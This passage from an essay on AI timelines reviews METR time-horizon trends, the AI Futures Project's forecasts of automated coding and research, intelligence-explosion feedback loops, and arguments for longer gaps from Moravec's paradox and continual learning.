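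Models soon outgrew the original tasks, so METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. The estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate for the period since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. Much of that change came from the choice of tasks. On the new set, GPT-5's estimated horizon is 55 percent longer, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 are 35 and 57 percent shorter, so the measured growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is faster.

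The first five rows below come from that revision. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The latest figure comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites the technology publication The Information.

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
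| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a work week | – |

METR published its most recent results on November 20, 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The paper used a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

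This pace has been hard to predict. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March she thought that was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. If a work week is 40 hours, the November figure lies between her two guesses, though METR measured it on different tasks.

### From an essay to a year's work

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time needed to reach a longer task is:

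time needed = doubling time × log₂(target length / present length)

Suppose an essay takes 1.5 hours and the target is a work year of 2,000 hours. The target is 1,333 times as long, which is about 10.4 doublings. The gap is roughly 3.5 years if each doubling takes four months, and about six years if each takes seven. The surveyed researchers' 35-year gap would require a doubling time of more than three years.

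Because the formula takes a logarithm, errors in the target task length matter much less than errors in the doubling time. Doubling the target length delays the forecast by only one doubling time, whereas the whole gap grows by three-quarters if the true doubling time is seven months instead of four.

The choice of target can still matter, because AI may only need to handle tasks much shorter than a year. People rarely do a year's work as one indivisible task. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share the debugging of a single failed test, but they can and should divide up a year-long software project. She suspects that many projects are really collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If that were true of all projects, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could divide up a project of any size among themselves. Going from a 40-hour horizon to an 80-hour one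 takes one doubling, or a few months, although doing the tasks reliably means succeeding more than 50 percent of the time.

Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from an understanding of the whole that the task list doesn't capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough that people don't need that understanding might take two months. Two months is about 330 hours, or three doublings beyond a work week. At four months per doubling, reaching that length would take about a year, instead of the few months in her example, and reaching the 2,000-hour target would take almost two years.

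### Clean tasks and messy work

METR warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day of someone's job. The people it timed were new to each task, so they were slower than an employee who knows the project. The tasks also have clear instructions and a definite right answer, unlike most jobs. The AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

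Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published on how their models perform in the companies' own research work. Naam converted the same models' scores on Epoch's capability index into METR horizons. At 80 percent success, the converted horizons were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI observed and 41 times longer than the one Google observed. Against the best model available on September 1, the ratio for OpenAI was 133, which implies that its models reached 80 percent success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

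Some of that difference may come from how the comparison was made. The horizons are conversions, not METR's own measurements, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If 15 percent were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. The table assumes the 12-minute figure is right and shows how much the starting point changes the wait for 2,000-hour tasks.

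| Starting point | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (METR's tasks, 50 percent success) | 5.6 | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 1.5 hours (an essay) | 10.4 | 3.5 years | 6.1 years |
| 12 minutes (OpenAI's own work, 80 percent success) | 13.3 | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

Even the most pessimistic starting point delays the forecast by only two and a half years at the fast rate. Naam's more damaging claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend. If the horizon doubles more slowly on real work, correcting the starting point won't fix the forecast. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to establish the doubling time on real work, but it is the right thing to measure.

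Other evidence suggests that real work is harder. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June and could not find the upper limit of the model's ability using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Yet on an open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

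### How far to trust the measurements

Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and METR had done it for only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January set and estimated the rest. By the spring, the best models were solving so many of the tasks that few failures remained for estimating the curve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* called the enlarged set nearly saturated within weeks of its release, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. With so few failures, small choices in the analysis have large effects. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake that had inflated recent horizons, and correcting it cut some of them by up to 20 percent.

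The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent. A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent pace. One bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to better workers, those tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than METR estimates, and the doubling time could change. *WeirdML Time Horizons* shows the same pattern on an unrelated set of machine-learning problems. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 38 hours there, three times METR's figure, but the doubling time was similar, at 4.8 months.

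A harder problem is whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has even steps like a thermometer's. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) let METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models determine how difficulty rises with task length, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

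GPT-4's time horizon was 3.5 minutes, so some of the rapid growth since 2023 came from this easy stretch. But growth did not slow afterwards. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which are both past that stretch, the horizon rose from 1 hour to 5.3 hours in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months.

### Whether growth will speed up or slow down

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The faster growth could be a lasting acceleration or a temporary boost. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January revision, attributes it to a temporary boost from reinforcement learning and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Developers could increase that kind of training very quickly while it used a small share of their compute, but once it uses a large share, it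 can't grow much faster than their total compute. This argument is plausible, and there is still time for the predicted slowdown, but it isn't visible yet in the November doubling time of 3.6 months.

Kokotajlo expected the opposite. He argued in his exchange with Ngo that AI able to do nearly all 2,000-second tasks, about half an hour each, would automate much of AI research and reach 10,000-second tasks in less than a year. He also thought that skill at medium-length tasks would carry over to longer ones with little extra training. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, considers METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

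If AI ever does as well as people on tasks of every length, its horizon will have no upper limit. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, which is a reason to expect growth to speed up eventually, but we can't infer from this when it will. METR found that steady doubling fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

### Where writing falls on the scale

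There is good reason to doubt the formula's assumption that an essay and a year of research lie on the same trend line. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it could already write a passable school essay, which takes a student about 25 times as long as GPT-4's 3.5-minute time horizon on software tasks. A forecaster who started from the length of the essay task and assumed a doubling every four months would have expected models to complete year-long tasks by September 2026, but the best models were in fact completing software tasks that take a person about a week. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects time horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

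Longer writing isn't always a longer task by METR's definition. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. At the essay's pace of 1,000 words in 90 minutes, a 100,000-word book takes 150 hours, or 6.6 doublings more than the essay. If the book is an anthology of unrelated essays, it is a 90-minute task done many times, and AI that can write one of the essays can write them all. A novel is a single long task, because a detail in the second chapter limits what can happen in the thirtieth, so only tests on whole books can show whether a model can write one.

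Extra time also improves writing less than it improves software. A programmer who spends another week on a bug is more likely to fix it, and can check the fix with tests. A dull essayist who spends another week on an essay will probably make it tidier but no more interesting. Ngo lists a short article as an hour's work and an insightful essay as a day's, but the extra hours don't make the essay insightful. He also predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would write publishable 50,000-word books but the best human writers would still write better novels, a difference that has little to do with length.

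The November results support the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument presumably takes much less time than the week-long software tasks that the best models complete.

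## The view that reasoning systems will soon automate AI research

Most trend-based forecasts assume that people will keep doing the research that improves AI. Some forecasters expect AI to take over that work soon, and think progress will then be faster than past trends suggest. They expect models to reason as well as people about code and mathematics, then do all the coding at an AI company, then all the research there, after which AI would improve quickly at everything else. This process could start before AI can write good novels or wire a house.

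The sequence begins with code and mathematics partly because AI is best at them. Another reason, given in *Will we have AGI by 2030?* by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, is that they have much in common with AI research. The article suggests that the resulting feedback loop could fit three to five years of progress into less than one.

### Why automating science would be enough

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky described a technology he called PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", which would do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It could be a single system or a collection of AIs, with some writing papers, others checking them for errors and "manager" AIs assigning the work. He argued that PASTA could transform the world without being AGI.

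Karnofsky's reason is that innovation depends on human minds, which are scarce and grow slowly in number. Computers already help with research, but every project still has to wait for people at some point, and PASTA would remove that wait. It could copy itself, and some of the ideas it produced would be ways to build better or cheaper copies, which would produce more ideas. Karnofsky thought this loop could cause explosive progress even if PASTA were only as good as people at making more PASTA.

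PASTA requires AI to master far fewer tasks than HLMI does. Its arrival depends on the slowest task to automate in research and development, rather than the slowest in all human work. A forecaster who is sure that automating house wiring will take forty years can therefore expect PASTA much sooner.

The argument doesn't by itself imply a near date. In 2021 Karnofsky estimated a more than 10 percent chance of PASTA by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Forecasters who give much earlier dates usually start from AI research, a narrower job that people do almost entirely on computers.

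### The AI Futures Model and its first anchor

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) quantifies the sequence. Its first milestone is the automated coder (AC), an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than give it up. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The last milestone before superintelligence is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model places a separate skill between coding and research called *research taste*, roughly the ability to choose experiments worth running.

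The model originally dated the AC using METR's time horizon. This required choosing a horizon long enough for an AC and estimating how much effective compute AI would need to reach it. The model's developers later concluded that this was a weak basis for the forecast, partly because nobody knows which horizon to choose, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the required horizon was three years of work at 80 percent success until April 2026, when he cut it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. With a steady four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the AC forward by about six months.

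The other, more serious weakness is that small differences in how long each doubling takes compared with the last add up quickly. Ten doublings of four months each take 40 months. If each takes 10 percent less time than the one before, all ten take 26 months, and if each takes 10 percent more, they take 64. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing the corresponding setting in the AI Futures Model could move the AC from 2028 to 2049, and argues that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine which setting is right.

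### Forecasting from coding speed

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other anchors. They prefer the one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and assume that the rest doubles at a steady rate:

months to AC = doubling time × log₂((required speed-up − 1) / (present speed-up − 1))

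Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028.

All three inputs are uncertain. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks those figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at about 4. The full AI Futures Model implies a higher requirement of 32, which its authors think is slightly too high. The table changes one of Kokotajlo's estimates at a time.

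| Change | Doublings needed | Months | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present speed-up of 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present speed-up of 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present speed-up of 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Required speed-up of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The forecast depends little on the requirement, which is the method's main advantage over the time horizon. It depends more on the doubling time, for which the evidence is thin. Anthropic's surveys gave a speed-up of 1.25 in September 2025 and of 4 in April 2026. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold in those seven months, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. This is lengthened to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo chose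 five months out of respect for colleagues who sensed slower growth.

Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but this doesn't affect the doubling time if they always exaggerate the excess by the same proportion. A bigger worry is that the first survey's figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second's is a geometric mean.

A reader's comment on the post raises a more basic problem. A speed-up measures how much AI helps engineers, but the AC milestone requires AI to replace them. Suppose AI does 95 percent of the coding work instantly and people must do the other 5 percent. The engineers are now 20 times as fast, which meets Kokotajlo's requirement, but without them the company would produce nothing. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, and by dating the AC's arrival to when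 AI can do them all alone. That assumption is reasonable for coding, but it can't be confirmed from the speed-up figures.

The remaining anchor is the leading AI company's annual revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is rising by about 15 points a year. The AI Futures Project extends that relationship, with somewhat slower growth, to a guess at what a company would earn when it had just built an AC. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to its customers, which the forecasters account for only by judgment when they choose their inputs. They give the speed-up the most weight, partly because the speed-up an AC would bring is clearer than the revenue.

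All three anchors gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is a fairly weak reason because the same few people guessed the inputs for every anchor, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored numbers that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple speed-up calculation before setting his own inputs.

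### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) treated 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

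The dates then moved earlier again. These are the medians of the two longest-serving forecasters for the AC:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the April change mostly to METR's revised tasks and the strong results of new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo's lower requirement for the AC accounts for the rest of the change in his forecast. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automated research even sooner.

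By August, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead disagreed much more about late dates than early ones. Their 10th percentiles all fell between January and June 2027. Their 90th percentiles were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead, whose median was January 2029, and October 2070 for Lifland. Lifland allows for mistakes in the model because doing so helped him before. An earlier model predicted a slightly stronger milestone for December 2028, but he preferred 2030, which he now thinks looks better. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

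The largest revision came less than three months later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35 to 65 percent chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only an even chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

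To get a new date from the old model, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. This method relies on the model's most extreme runs, just after events had shown that its typical runs were wrong. They also made simpler extrapolations, which give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

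Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, also went from expecting superintelligence in "the better part of a decade" to expecting it by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the AI Futures Project is right about the direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent. He suspects many people are reacting to evidence they should have taken seriously months earlier.

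### When a feedback loop speeds up

Automated research doesn't necessarily lead to accelerating progress. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so the next doubling takes more work. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare these effects using the returns to software research, *r*. This is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research done so far doubles. It follows that

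time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If *r* is 0.5, the next three take 24, 48 and 96 months, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for research that is only partly automated. In his model, acceleration sustains itself only if AI does its existing share of the research with less computing power and also takes over more of the tasks that people still do. Neither kind of progress can replace the other, so AI that did 90 percent of the work with ever less computing power would still have to wait for people to do the last 10 percent. Using data on recent progress, Tadepalli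 found that AI was probably taking over tasks fast enough, but that efficiency was improving at close to the minimum rate required. Acceleration was self-sustaining in 49 percent of his simulations.

Even when *r* is above 1, the acceleration can't go on forever. With *r* at 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 41 months. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call sustained growth like this a strong assumption, because frictions in finite systems usually make growth level off into an S-curve long before that. Nobody knows when this would happen in AI research. But even a brief acceleration could matter for TAI, because a few years' worth of progress in a few months might be enough.

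### Experiments and computing power

AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments, which need chips. If a company had a million automated researchers but no new chips, they would wait a long time to run their experiments. If progress grows with the square root of labor and the square root of computing power, a hundred times as much labor with the same chips would speed up progress only tenfold. If labor can't substitute for experiments at all, extra researchers eventually add nothing.

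Some discoveries may be especially hard to make with little computing power. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with the researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson, gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which shows its advantages only at large scale. Automated researchers that tested ideas on small models might reject a design that would work well in large ones.

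Defenders of the loop reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them, and that better researchers waste fewer experiments. Lifland's median estimate is that the best human researchers have about four times the research taste of a typical one. AI that surpassed them could get much more out of the same chips. This is a good reply to the claim that fixed hardware would stop progress, but training each new model would still cause a delay. When the AI Futures Project added that delay to its forecasting model in August, very fast takeoffs became less likely.

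*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that more computing power for experiments is a likely driver of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. To the extent that this is right, the acceleration came from buying chips and will not reinforce itself in the way the November forecasts assume.

### Judgment that lags behind coding

It is easier for a computer to check whether code runs than whether a research question is worth asking. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify. People would still do the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalize, so they would remain a bottleneck. Narayanan cites software engineering as a precedent, because some companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers.

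The AI Futures Model partly allows for this by treating research taste separately from coding. Halstead also cites early results in which one model, Claude Opus 5, matched human experts in research taste. But those results come from tasks with checkable answers, where the objection is weakest. Halstead himself takes a version of the objection seriously, and suggests that AI's "epistemics and alignment" might improve more slowly than its technical skill and delay the AC.

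### From AI research to everything else

The step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outdoes experts in every field may be the hardest to defend. Tadepalli points out that many people with late forecasts already accept that AI may automate AI research. They doubt that the resulting AI will be good at other work, because it may need data that nobody has collected, so faster AI research would not be evidence against their view. 80,000 Hours also takes seriously the possibility that AI will keep struggling with long, ill-defined work and remain a tool.

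Davidson thinks data bottlenecks wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion. Learning from less data is itself a problem in AI research, so automated researchers could work on it directly. People can master a new profession with far less data than today's models use, so better methods must be possible. Even a very capable learner will still have to wait for some information, such as the results of a drug trial that follows patients for three years.

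The length of the gap therefore depends heavily on how well skill at AI research carries over to other fields. If it carries over easily, AI could outdo top experts at nearly everything less than five years after GPT-4 wrote passable essays in March 2023. If every field needs its own experiments and data, TAI could still be many years away even if AI research is fully automated in 2027.

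## The view that missing abilities and slow adoption keep the gap long

Most jobs require abilities besides writing fluently and solving well-posed problems, such as handling objects, learning unfamiliar work within a few months and coping with unexpected events. Forecasters who expect a long gap think that AI lacks some of these abilities and can get much better at writing and reasoning without acquiring them.

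Many also expect companies, hospitals and governments to take years to use whatever AI can do. This would delay only the transformation that follows AGI, whereas a missing ability would delay AGI itself. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who made a well-known argument about a missing ability, dismisses the argument about slow adoption.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement was "difficult or impossible". People now call this contrast Moravec's paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan illustrates it with a chess-playing robot, for which choosing the move is easy and physically making it is hard.

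Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to explain the pattern in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). Erdil estimates that a brain does the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second, which adds up to 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP over a billion seconds, or about 30 years. Leading models had already used at least that much compute and far more data, so they would be superhuman if they learned as efficiently as brains. Brains must therefore have better algorithms, at least for some tasks.

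Those algorithms came from evolution, which can't have stored the skills in our genes because the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, while the brain's connections hold something like 100 terabytes. Evolution could only improve the way brains learn, and it had the most time to do this for seeing and moving, where selection was also strongest. Mathematics and writing are too recent for evolution to have done the same for them. Erdil adds that people misjudge difficulty because they call a task hard when the best performers are far ahead of everyone else. Walking looks easy because nearly everyone can do it.

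On this view, AI should take over software engineering, the abstract parts of research and even novel-writing before it replaces plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. That is a good reason to expect HLMI late, because HLMI includes surgery, but not to expect AGI late if AGI covers only cognitive tasks. It also suggests that automated research could come early.

The paradox no longer fully holds for perception. By Erdil's own account, computers matched people in the 2010s at outlining objects in photographs. It has held up longer for movement, and Hassabis still considered robotics a long way behind in January 2026. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, doubts that hardware is the main obstacle, because people can do useful work with existing robots by remote control after very little training. To teach a robot to fold laundry on its own, by contrast, developers have to collect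 data in a thousand different homes. If Patel is right, progress in robotics depends mainly on developing AI that learns as quickly as a human operator.

Narayanan considers the paradox neither true nor useful, and more a statement of technologists' values than of fact, according to the Berkman Klein Center's notice about the essay (2026). One reason to doubt the paradox is that people remember the examples that fit it and overlook tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as sorting a short list, or hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices. Erdil's version is less vulnerable to this objection because it explains the pattern without relying on the examples, though he calls it speculative.

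### Erdil's twenty years

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years, or roughly 2045, for AI to be able to do all remote work, and a 30 percent chance that this would happen within ten years. Remote work excludes jobs such as plumbing and surgery, so clumsy robots don't explain the delay. Erdil instead uses Moravec's paradox to argue that AI's advantage in speed and cost should keep shrinking as it takes on work that people do well. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, which brains did not evolve to do, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at jobs such as researching a question on the web.

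He infers that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains it replaces. If the price of computing keeps falling at its usual rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10^20 FLOP 20 years from now. Spending $10 trillion a year would then pay for about 10^26 FLOP per second. All the world's brains do about 10^25 FLOP per second, assuming 10^15 each. Nvidia's data-center chips could do about 4 × 10^21 at the end of 2024.

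This calculation counts too many brains. To replace remote workers, AI would only have to match their brains during working hours. Suppose a billion people do such work for 40 of the week's 168 hours. Matching them would take about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP per second, which is 60 times the 2024 figure, or about six doublings, compared with 11 for all the world's brains. Six could be too few, because some chips are busy with training and AI might use computing power less efficiently than a brain does, but the comparison with brains doesn't by itself lead to 2045.

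Erdil also used revenue to estimate a date. People worldwide earn roughly $20 trillion a year from work they could do from home. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s and, after inflation, at most twice more by 2025. In his preferred forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30 percent with each doubling. Each doubling then takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, so if the first took one year, the seventh would take more than eight.

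Rapid growth usually slows down, but the AI Futures Project's figures imply that the leading AI company's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year. Anyone who repeats the argument in late 2026 therefore has to explain when the slowdown will start. Erdil's reasoning about speed has held up better, because the speed advantage METR found, usually several-fold, is within his factor of ten.

### Learning on the job

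In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argues that language models don't keep getting better at a job the way people do. He spent more than a hundred hours building tools from language models for a podcast. The models rewrote transcripts, picked out clips and drafted passages of essays, all short tasks that involved only language, and he rated them five out of ten. The score bothered him less than the fact that it never rose. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. A model's suggestions improved when he corrected it during a session, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

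Researchers call the missing ability *continual learning*. Written instructions are a poor substitute for it. Patel compares them to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, sending the student away after the first mistake, and giving notes on the mistake to the next student. Nobody would learn to play this way. He estimated that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because a system that can't build up context can do only parts of a job.

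At that time he gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. In December he wrote that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He also pointed out that AI companies were paying for special training in web browsing and spreadsheets, which would be pointless if models were about to learn such things for themselves.

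That inference is weak, because a company that expected models to learn on the job in three years would still want to sell a model that could use a spreadsheet now. Patel considers a related reply, that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools but thinks most jobs depend on local knowledge. At a dinner, a biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher there answered that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel argues that nobody would build a separate training program for each laboratory's slides and then another for the next small task, whereas a new employee would learn these tasks on the job.

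In a reply to the June post, Ryan Greenblatt thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. Models are worse at judging their own results and learn less from each one, but he considers these differences of degree, and both were already shrinking. He also doubts that a lack of such learning is what usually limits AI. In software, models at that time did worse than people given only three hours for a task, who had little time to learn on the job.

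Greenblatt also argues that AGI may not need to learn as efficiently as people do. A human lifetime of thought takes perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and companies would soon be training models with 10^27, over 3,000 times as much. A model that used that compute as efficiently as a brain does would immediately be vastly superhuman. He therefore expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best human learners. An *AI 2027* co-author replied that automated research would then solve continual learning quickly, and put the chance of this at 50% by the end of 2028. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give itself that ability.

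Part of the argument is now out of date. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 show that models can learn quickly within a session. Astra did much better when the software preserved its earlier reasoning, which shows why memory matters. But a puzzle takes far less time than the six months Patel expects a video editor to spend learning his preferences. Epoch AI's late-2026 trial of models on its own work is closer to what he had in mind. No model met the standard for an employee, although the trial can't show whether poor learning was the cause. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, so he no longer treats continual learning as a reason for a gap of decades.

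### Data and novelty

A related complaint is that models need far more examples than people do. Someone who heard or read 150 words a minute for ten hours a day would take in about 660 million words by the age of 20, or a little under a billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 17,000 times as many. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because children also learn from what they see and touch, and because a language model can answer questions on more subjects, including law, chemistry and Portuguese, than any 20-year-old can. Still, much of the difference is probably real.

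If a model needs thousands of examples to learn what a person learns from three, it will do badly where data is scarce, especially in new situations that have no examples yet. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem. A month earlier, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had said on the same podcast that AGI was still a decade away.

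A system that learns inefficiently can still be useful if what it learns is easy to copy. A company can install what one self-driving car learns in all of its cars, whereas a human driver's experience helps only that driver. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes self-driving cars as safer than human drivers, even though teenagers learn to drive with much less practice. This reply works for jobs that thousands of people do in much the same way, but less well for the macrophages or for a company's one-off reorganization.

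The broad claim that AI can't handle novelty is no longer tenable, because neither the Navier–Stokes proof nor the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles were in anyone's training data. In mathematics and puzzles, though, a model can make many attempts and find out which ones worked. Inefficient learning should still hurt its performance where it gets few attempts and slow or ambiguous feedback, as in much of management and experimental science.

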